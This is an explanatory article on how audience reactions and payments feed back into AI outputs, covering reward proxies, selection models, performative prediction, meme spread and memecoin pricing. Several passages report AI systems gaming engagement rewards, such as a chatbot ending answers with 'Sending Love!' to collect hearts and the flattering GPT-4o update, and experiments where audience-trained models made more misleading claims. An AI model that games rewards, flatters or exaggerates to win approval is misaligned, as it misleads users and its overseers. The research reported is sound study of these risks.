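# Feedback loops between AI outputs, online audiences and financial incentives

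## How an audience's reward gets back to an AI system

AI systems publish text, images, video and music on the same platforms that people use, and audiences like, share, rate, skip or pay for what they publish. When those reactions change what a system publishes next, they create a feedback loop. Researchers knew this pattern from recommender systems, the programs that pick which posts, products or routes to show each user, before chatbots became common. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommender trains on users' choices and then steers their next choices, which become new training data. With generative AI, both the program that ranks posts and the program that writes them can adapt to the audience.

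Most AI systems that write text are language models. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it post, search or send money.

### The four parties

One party is the AI system together with its operator, the person or firm that runs the system and decides what it may publish. An outsider often cannot tell whether the model or the operator chose a given post. The platform hosts the post and ranks it, and the ranking largely determines how many people see it. The audience reads or watches the post and reacts. Engagement is the measurable part of that reaction, such as likes, shares, replies, views and time spent. The payers may be advertisers, subscribers,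 a fund that the platform runs for creators, or people who buy a crypto token.

Under revenue sharing, a platform passes part of its advertising or subscription income to the people who post, usually in some proportion to views. A crypto token, by contrast, is a unit that people can own and trade on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders keep tokens in a wallet, an account that opens with a secret key, and any person or program with the key can spend them. News stories about tokens usually give a market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but nobody could withdraw that sum. If a billion tokens exist and the last buyer paid one cent for one of them, the market capitalisation is $10 million, but the remaining buyers may have only $50,000 between them.

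In machine learning, a reward is a number that a model is trained to increase. A reward from an online audience is anything that makes an output more likely to recur: a thumbs-up, a view count, a payout, a rise in a token's price. Nearly all of these are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji as a proxy for users' satisfaction with Meta's chatbot. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, but hearts were a decent proxy, since a rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. When training pushed too hard for hearts, they stopped reflecting satisfaction, and the chatbot began to end its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

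### Five return paths

An audience's reward can reach an AI system's later outputs by five routes, called return paths. The speeds in the table are approximate.

| Return path | Example | Typical speed | Who selects | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | A chatbot's training favours answers that earn hearts | Days per training run, weeks or months between releases | Users, through a reward model that the developer builds | Rating logs and old model versions, usually private |
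| Training on collected text | A popular AI-written post ends up in a later model's training data | A year or more | Voters, then whoever sets the data filter | Public posts and scores; the effect of any one post is very hard to trace |
| Memory or prompt | An agent's next prompt includes the like counts of its last posts | Minutes to days | The model, from whatever the operator feeds it | Prompts and memory files, if the operator keeps them |
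| The operator's choice | A page owner reuses the prompt behind a hit video | Hours to weeks | The operator | Test results, or nothing at all |
| Survival in a market | Agents that earn money stay online and other operators copy them | Days to months | Payers and imitators | Public ledgers and store rankings; failures leave little |

Training on ratings changes the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, on a smaller set of examples or toward a chosen reward. Users cannot grade every draft, so Meta's team first trained a reward model, a second model that predicts whether an answer will earn a heart, on a million past answers. The chatbot then produced four answers to each prompt, and training made answers like the highest-scoring one more probable. One round took a day or two on 256 graphics chips. Firms have a motive to train this way. *On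 Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that user feedback costs the provider nothing and that a model that pleases users tends to raise usage. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering people.

Developers can train a chatbot on ratings that people gave for other reasons. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used about 400,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. They trained a reward model to predict which comments had done well relative to the comment they answered, then fine-tuned several language models to produce text that it scored highly. Factual accuracy fell in every condition, even when the fine-tuning used ordinary chat prompts and no Reddit text, which suggests that the loss came from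 the votes.

Votes can also decide which text is used to train future models. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts that scored 3 or more, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. The GPT-2 paper, in the passage reproduced in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, treated that score as a hint that readers found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". *GASTON* (2026), a model of Reddit's users and communities, used a threshold of 25. An AI-written post that meets such a threshold becomes training data, though this can take a long time. *FlexOlmo* (2025), for example, drew on a copy of Reddit from March 2023. The post goes into whichever model the collector trains next, so the benefit may go to a different firm from the one whose system wrote the post.

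Text of this sort can change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixes of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on questions that matched those documents, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. No audience had picked the documents, so the experiment tested how text affects behaviour but not how popularity affects the text.

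The fastest way for an audience's reward to get back to a language model is through its prompt, which doesn't require changing the model's weights. Many agents also keep a memory, a file of notes that is added to later prompts. If the prompt lists last week's posts with their like counts, the model can imitate the popular ones in its next post within minutes, though it may also ignore them.

Operators often choose between versions of an AI system by A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users and comparing how the groups behave. Taobao Live, a Chinese livestream-shopping service, tested two versions of its AI sales avatar on nearly 2 million visitors. According to *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), the newer version led to more product page views per visitor. A firm that keeps the better-performing version changes its later output without training the model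 on any user ratings. People who mass-produce low-effort AI content, known as AI slop, can select what to make in the same way using only view counts.

Meta combined training with selection to develop the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the characters and seven-day A/B tests of the public ones. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. But activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta had therefore found the reward model to be a bad proxy by checking it against engagement, which is also a proxy. The team attributed the fall to overfitting, meaning that training had exploited quirks of the reward model, and set a limit of 65% on such win rates.

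A market can favor some AI systems over others even if no single system changes. Users had made more than 3 million custom chatbots for OpenAI's GPT Store by January 2024. The store put the best-rated ones at the top of each category, where new users would find them and other builders could copy them. Tokens add money to this process. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, became associated with a memecoin (a token whose price rests mainly on attention). After buyers drove up the memecoin's price, other operators launched agents with their own tokens.

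### Telling a loop from a chain

Suppose a model produces a picture, a recommender amplifies it, two million people look at it and the operator receives a payout. If the operator then closes the account and nobody imitates the picture, the reward doesn't influence any later output, so there is no feedback loop. View counts and earnings alone are therefore weak evidence of a loop.

Engineers call a system closed-loop when its output returns as an input to one of its parts, and open-loop otherwise. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it lent to is in a loop, because its decisions determine its next data. If it somehow learned whether every applicant would repay, including those it refused, it could retrain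 every night without creating this loop. Likewise, frequent updates to a chatbot are weak evidence of a loop unless someone shows that the audience's reactions to earlier outputs went into them.

One way to test whether an audience's reward gets back to an AI system is to ask if changing only the reward would change the system's next outputs. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) gives the formula O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t)) for this cycle, where O is the system's output, I is the user input it senses, and α sets how much that input counts. If α is zero, the next output is the same whether people approve or disapprove.

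Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no heart reward, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. The tone also became visibly more bubbly. Hearts on old answers had shaped new answers, which earned more hearts, so the experiment covered one full cycle of the feedback loop.

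Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a contrasting case. Agents there post, comment and vote, so feedback is plentiful. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) split each agent's posts into successive batches and measured whether each batch moved toward the best-scoring 30% of the previous one and away from the worst-scoring 30%. They then repeated the measurement with randomly shuffled scores. The results were nearly the same, so the real votes predicted the agents' next posts no better than the shuffled scores did.

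Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, that agents posted more and strayed further from the personas in their profiles after their most upvoted post. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and they also found that agents drift from their personas during their first week in any case, with average similarity falling from 0.509 to 0.476. Later posts would therefore look less faithful even without upvotes. The shuffled comparison is the better test of whether votes affect content, but it does not settle whether they make agents post more often.

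An audience's reward can shape a model's outputs even if the model does not seek likes. One way to find where the optimisation happens is to ask what would change if the reward stopped. This test resembles the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), under which a system is an agent if it would behave differently once its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails, because it would not adapt if someone swapped its heater for a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that made it passes. Similarly, a chatbot with frozen weights and no record of reactions in its prompt would not change if the likes stopped, but the firm that retrains it would respond. Optimisation can happen entirely in the training process, the operator's habits or the market,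 and the outputs will still drift toward whatever is rewarded.

### What each kind of evidence can show

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo et al., 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether they use real data or simulation and whether they are controlled or observational. The same distinctions matter when studying AI systems that publish.

Pedreschi and colleagues review a theoretical model in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows users' interests, and some randomness in users' choices slows the narrowing. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which real platforms may not meet.

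Experiments can establish cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write two sales pitches for a product, let 20 simulated customers choose between them, and fine-tuned the model on the winner. The customers were language models instructed to play people, but real people share their tastes to some extent. When one model had also trained on the simulated customers' comments, human participants picked its text over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. A simulation cannot show how strongly a live market would push in the same direction.

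Field observation involves real audiences and real money, and it can reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate. But it is hard to establish causes this way. A topic may spread because the audience rewarded it or because it was in the news that day, and the platforms hold most of the data that could distinguish these explanations.

A case report follows one system closely enough to show who wrote the prompt, who approved the post and when the money arrived. It is therefore the best evidence on whether a model, a person or a market was steering. One good case can prove that something can happen, but it can't show how often. People also tend to write up the systems that made a lot of money or went badly wrong, so a collection of cases is a skewed sample.

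Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to observe a whole feedback loop, researchers need records from each stage: what the system showed people, how they reacted, and how the system was then retrained on those reactions. Both Han and colleagues and Nie and colleagues had such records because they worked at Meta. Outsiders usually see only the posts and like counts, and have to infer the rest.

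## What formal models predict

Complete records of a feedback loop are rare, so researchers also use mathematical models to work out what a loop would do under stated assumptions. Five simple models, which cover much of the subject, describe an operator picking the best-scoring draft, a program retraining on data it has influenced, an audience copying some ideas more than others, sellers competing for the same customers, and buyers pushing up the price of a token.

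### Picking the best-scoring draft

Suppose an AI system writes ten drafts of a post and its operator publishes the one that a scoring program rates highest. Machine-learning researchers call this best-of-n sampling. Suppose also that a draft's score S is the sum of its quality Q and its exaggeration E:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), with the same standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The score adds Q and E, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of either one. The winning score is therefore, on average, 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 times the standard deviation of Q or E above the mean. Half of that increase comes from exaggeration, which rises by an average of 1.09 standard deviations even though nobody trained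 or asked the model to exaggerate.

Quality also rises by 1.09 standard deviations over a random draft, but the operator could have raised it by 1.54 by selecting directly on quality. Writing a hundred drafts instead of ten raises each gain from 1.09 to only 1.77.

Selecting drafts by a proxy for quality does little harm when the proxy's errors are small and unrelated to quality. If exaggeration (E) is uncorrelated with quality (Q), its share of the gain in score is Var(E) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If exaggeration has a third of quality's standard deviation, its share is a tenth. The result is worse when drafts with more exaggeration tend to have lower quality. If exaggeration has twice quality's standard deviation and the correlation between them is −0.6, the best-scoring of ten drafts will on average have 1.34 standard deviations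 more exaggeration and 0.19 standard deviations less quality than a randomly chosen draft.

The effect of selecting by a score also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how well a score tracks the true goal among the top-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among these options falls toward zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme values are more common, the correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then produces worse results on the true goal. For such errors, the paper's rule of thumb is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all options. A correlation of 0.99 would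 justify keeping the top 14%, but keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this to training. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from the original model, to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty can make the chatbot more and more useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the original. When they measured an open reward model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chatbot, the distribution looked close to normal, which is reassuring because normal distributions are light-tailed. But they think real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, and dependence can be very damaging. In one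 example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so maximising the proxy minimises the goal.

Raw view counts are more worrying than reward model scores because a few posts get a huge share of all views. Unless quality varies as much as view counts do, most of a viral post's views must come from something other than quality.

More drafts can help at first and then hurt. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed questions that have right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, a right answer usually wins among a few drafts, but an unusually high-scoring wrong one wins among many. With normal scores, the crossover comes at roughly

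n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover is at about 7 drafts. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is at about 3,000. The same arithmetic applies to honest and exaggerated posts if honest ones do better on average but exaggerated ones have a wider spread.

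How hard an operator can safely optimise also depends on how much feedback it has. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true reward rises and then falls as optimisation against a proxy continues. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also examined the effect of the amount of data. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model from where it started. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. It also makes sense to increase K no faster than log M, since beyond that point training is likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

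*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. The result also allows for an intermediate level of capability that avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

Selection alone does not create a feedback loop, because the same model writes the drafts each time and tomorrow's ten drafts will be no more exaggerated than today's. If the operator fine-tuned the model until its average draft was as exaggerated as the previous winner, and the drafts stayed as varied as before, the next round of selection would add another 1.09 standard deviations of exaggeration.

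### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The selection model treats the audience as fixed. But a recommender or chatbot can change the people whose reactions it later trains on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem into a general form. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss, meaning its error on a data point Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

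PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ*), the distribution of that data. A stable model is the best one for the data it currently gets. Another model might still have a lower performative risk (its expected loss on the data that results from its own use), because using it would change the data.

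Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same calculation works for a recommender that forecasts how often people will click on posts about AI disasters. Suppose 70% would click if the forecast had no influence. The recommender shows these posts more prominently when the forecast is higher, and each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to the click rate. The first model forecasts 70%, and once it is in use, 74% of people click. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, and it settles at 75%. That forecast is accurate, but the recommender caused five percentage points of the click rate.

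The forecast with the lowest performative risk also differs from the stable one. If loss is the squared error, it is 83.3%, although only 76.7% of people would then click. The overestimate adds some error, but it also leads more people to click, which makes their behavior more uniform and whether each person clicks easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 at the stable forecast to 0.1833.

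Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upward around its minimum by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the click example, the distance shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

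If the audience reacts more strongly to the model's forecasts, retraining may never settle. In another example, everyone does the opposite of what the model forecasts. Nobody clicks if the forecast is 50% or more, and everybody clicks if it is lower, so the retrained forecast jumps between 0% and 100% forever. People who avoid whatever seems too popular would produce a milder version of this effect.

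Convergence does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. Developers can make convergence more likely by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this method converges for a broader class of problems.

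The theorem requires a simple bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when it is used, but real audiences get bored, learn to recognise AI-written text and move to other platforms.

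A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when learning algorithms do the latter. The paper defines an incentive to change the users as present if doing so would improve the program's score. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not respond to it, for example because training grades each prediction only by its immediate result.

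In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers. Zero was the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next turn. Ordinary training produced the intended guesses. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the scoring rule stayed the same, large populations often learned to make the bad guess, because learners that had made their later predictions easier scored better and were copied.

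A simulated news service produced a similar result. In the simulation, showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked the articles used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so it cannot show how large they are on real platforms, only that a change in training method can strengthen them. To stop learners from benefiting from their own earlier influence, the researchers also moved them between copies of the environment. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

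An operator can do something like population-based training by hand. Suppose an operator runs twenty accounts and each month replaces the weakest four with copies of the strongest four. This favours accounts that have made their followers easier to please, even if the model writes each post without taking later posts into account.

### Ideas that spread by copying

An idea can spread through an audience even if no one retrains a model. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads by imitation much as a gene spreads by reproduction. Memetic fitness is how readily a meme gets copied, whether or not it is true or useful.

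The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing variants change when some get copied more than others. In its round-by-round form, it is

p′ = p × f / F

where p is a variant's share now, p′ is its share in the next round, f is its copying rate and F is the average copying rate of all the variants. Suppose 2% of posts use a new catchphrase, and people copy those posts 10% more often than the rest. The ratio of posts with the phrase to posts without it starts at 2 to 98 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln(49) / ln(1.1) = 41 rounds.

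The growth would be easy to miss at first. After ten rounds the phrase is still in only 5% of posts, but once it is in half of them, it reaches 90% in 23 more rounds. Reaching half takes about six weeks if a round is a day of posting, or four decades if each round is a new generation of language models that takes a year and is trained on the last one's popular output. Halving the advantage roughly doubles the time.

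The equation assumes a large population and a constant advantage. But jokes lose some of their advantage as they go stale, and chance matters a great deal when a variant is rare. If a phrase starts in a single post, and each post leads to a random number of copies in the next round (Poisson-distributed, with an average of 1.1), the phrase will die out about five times in six. So a phrase that spread widely may have been lucky as well as catchy, and many equally catchy phrases will have vanished early.

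In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that two cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without one having inherited its form from the other. People often reconstruct an idea from what they already know instead of copying it. Someone who sees a wobbly drawing of a star will usually draw a tidy one, because they recognise what it was meant to be. Retellings of a story also tend to drift toward a familiar plot. Sperber and Claidière call this tendency "attraction" in *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), and note that they disagree with the cultural-evolution researchers Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd about its role.

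Reconstruction can reverse the model's prediction. If people who copy the new catchphrase turn it back into the ordinary wording 10% of the time, its growth factor is at most 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it dies out despite its copying advantage. If the phrase has no copying advantage, but people who repeat any other wording turn it into the catchphrase 10% of the time, the phrase spreads from 2% to half the population in about seven rounds, compared with 41 when it had only the copying advantage.

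Many AI agents run on the same few language models. Two agents may produce the same phrase because their shared training makes it likely, even if neither has read the other's posts. To show that a phrase spread by copying, a researcher would need to show that agents that had seen it used it more than similar agents that had not.

### Two sellers who both exaggerate

Competition can make exaggeration pay even for sellers who would rather all be honest. Suppose two sellers use AI to write their advertisements. Their monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, depend on what both of them do:

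| | Seller B is honest | Seller B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 25, B earns 60 |
| Seller A exaggerates | A earns 60, B earns 25 | A earns 35, B earns 35 |

Whatever seller B does, seller A earns 10 more by exaggerating, and the same is true for B. So both exaggerate, customers learn to distrust both and buy less, and each seller earns 35 instead of the 50 they would earn if neither exaggerated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

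El and Zou called their experiment on competing language models *Moloch's Bargain*, borrowing a name the blogger Scott Alexander had popularised. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value. Those who refuse lose out, and once everybody has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and all are worse off. Moloch is a biblical god whose worshippers sacrificed children, and Alexander took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander finds it useful to imagine such a system as an agent because this makes it obvious that nobody is in charge.

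Liability is one kind of pressure that can break the trap. In this example, exaggerating gains a seller $10,000 a month, so an expected penalty above that makes honesty the better choice whatever the rival does. If regulators catch one case in five, the fine has to exceed $50,000.

Repeat custom similarly makes exaggeration unprofitable if customers who feel cheated take away more than $10,000 worth of future business. Reputation extends this effect to people who have not bought anything yet, as long as they can find out how earlier buyers fared. They can learn this from reviews, but sellers may also use AI to write misleading ones.

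The sellers may also restrain each other. Suppose each stays honest until the other exaggerates, and from then on always exaggerates. A seller who exaggerates first gains 10 that month but loses 15 in every later month. If δ is the probability that the competition continues for another month, staying honest is at least as profitable when 15δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.4. The blog Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* similarly argues that repeated dealings favour cooperation, and that Alexander's pessimism depends on treating people as completely selfish. But two sellers can watch each other much more easily than two thousand can, and permanent mutual exaggeration is also a stable outcome of the repeated game.

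All these pressures are weak against someone who can disappear. An operator who runs a hundred disposable accounts can drop one after a complaint and lose almost nothing. Its δ is close to zero, and regulators may not know whom to fine.

The trap also depends on the numbers in the table. If an exaggerating seller facing an honest rival earned only 45, because customers could easily spot the exaggeration, two honest sellers would have no reason to start exaggerating. Claims that competition makes AI systems deceptive therefore need evidence that deception wins customers, and that the harm comes too late to deter it or falls on someone else.

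### Token prices and attention

Audiences can also pay for attention by buying tokens. Many tokens trade against an automated pool that holds both tokens and an established coin. The common rule is that the number of coins x times the number of tokens y stays constant when people trade, and that the price is x/y:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and 1,000,000 tokens, and 10,000,000 tokens exist in total. The price is 0.0001 coins, so the market capitalisation is 1,000 coins. Someone then buys tokens with 10 coins. The pool now holds 110 coins and must hold 909,091 tokens to keep the product of the two amounts constant, so the buyer receives 90,909 tokens. The new price is 110 / 909,091 = 0.000121 coins. The 10-coin purchase has raised the market capitalisation by 210 coins, to 1,210.

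If holders sold every token outside the pool, the pool would hold all 10,000,000 tokens and 10 coins. The sellers would share 100 coins, about 8% of the market capitalisation, and the last to sell would get the worst price.

A bonding curve is a formula that sets a new token's price from the amount of money that buyers have put in so far. It lets anyone launch a token without first finding coins for a pool. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, describe the curve on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain, whose coin is SOL. The formula starts as if the pool contained 30 SOL, although it contains none. As buyers add x SOL, the price is

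P = (30 + x)² / k

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives the same kind of formula and shows that the price rises at an increasing rate as money comes in. Once buyers have put in 85 SOL, the price is (115/30)² = 14.7 times its starting value. The token then "graduates" to an ordinary pool, which takes over the 85 SOL. Its market capitalisation is then about 411 SOL, or roughly $69,000 when Marino and colleagues collected their data, and the 85 SOL behind it is about a fifth of that.

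People can always sell to the bonding curve without finding a buyer, but *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) notes that they can never take out more than the real SOL the curve holds. Early buyers profit only if others buy after them and they sell before those later buyers do.

Marino and colleagues counted 655,770 new tokens on Pump.fun in September 2025, of which 4,338, or about one in 150, graduated. The best predictor of graduation was a fast build-up of money through a small number of trades. Among tokens past the intermediate stages, those heavily traded by bots were less likely to graduate. A token's creator receives 0.3% of the value of each trade, so creators can earn from attention even if the price ends where it began.

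A rising price can attract attention, which brings new buyers, who raise the price again. A simple model of this loop has one parameter, r, the number of coins of new buying that follow from each coin spent in the previous round. If r is below 1, each round of buying is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. In that case, a first purchase of b coins leads to b / (1 − r) coins of buying in total. With r = 0.5, the 10 coins in the earlier example lead to 20, and the market capitalisation levels off at 1,440 coins. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last. With r = 1.2, the same 10 coins lead to about 260 over ten rounds, and the market capitalisation reaches about 12,900.

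No real token can keep r above 1 for long. The supply of people who have not heard of it runs out, early buyers start to sell, and the same purchase moves the price by a smaller percentage as the pool grows. Spending ten coins raises the price by 21% when the pool has 100 coins, but by less than 6% when it has 360. The loop can also run in reverse, when a falling price frightens holders into selling. It is hard to estimate r from a price chart because a celebrity's post or a listing on a large exchange can bring in many buyers who were not responding to the earlier price rise.

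Traders can keep a rally going among themselves without changing what any AI agent publishes, unless information about the price reaches the agent or its operator.

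## Experiments that train models on simulated audiences

Formal models are built on assumptions about how an audience reacts and how a program adapts to it. Researchers have to train a language model to learn what it picks up from an audience's approval. Training on the public would be slow and expensive, and some of the resulting advice could hurt people, so most experiments simulate the audience with other language models prompted to react as customers, voters or users. El and Zou trained models this way to win sales, votes and likes. About a year earlier, Williams and colleagues had trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both studies found more misleading output after training, but the effects were far larger in the earlier one, partly because many of its simulated users rewarded harmful answers.

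### Training on the winning message

El and Zou gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks. In the sales task, the model read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it turned a US congressional candidate's biography into a short speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to get the most likes. In every task, El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source. They used 1,024 source texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

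GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The two sample characters in the paper are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each source text, the model being trained wrote two messages, with some reasoning before each. Every character commented on both messages and chose one, and the message with the most votes won.

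El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to reproduce the winning one. It minimises the loss

L_RFT = −E[log π(m* | a)]

where a is the source text, m* is the winning message together with the reasoning before it, π(m* | a) is the probability that the model gives to that text, and E is the average over the training examples. Lowering this loss makes winning messages more probable. The margin of victory does not appear in the formula, so a pitch that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0.

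El and Zou's other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of the two messages:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, tᵢ is the comment from audience member i, the sum runs over all 20 members, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight on the comments. Votes only record which message won, so the comments are meant to show the model which parts of a message worked. But this method also trains the model on a lot of text written by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou acknowledge that the trained model might pick up stylistic cues from that text, and that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style.

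El and Zou trained each model on one pass through its data. They did not show the trained models' new messages to the audience for another round of training, so the experiment covers a single turn of the feedback loop.

### Large percentages from small rates

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on the test texts. They report the excess win rate, which is the trained model's win percentage minus 50. To measure harm, they had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a fixed question, called a probe, about every message.

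| Task and model | Training | Excess win rate (points) | Misleading or unsupported claims | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection | +0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | Populism 26.69% → 30.01% |
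| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | Populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | Rejection | +4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | Unsafe advice 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | Unsafe advice 1.60% → 1.86% |
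| Social media, Llama | Rejection | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | Unsafe advice 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | Unsafe advice 0.98% → 1.37% |

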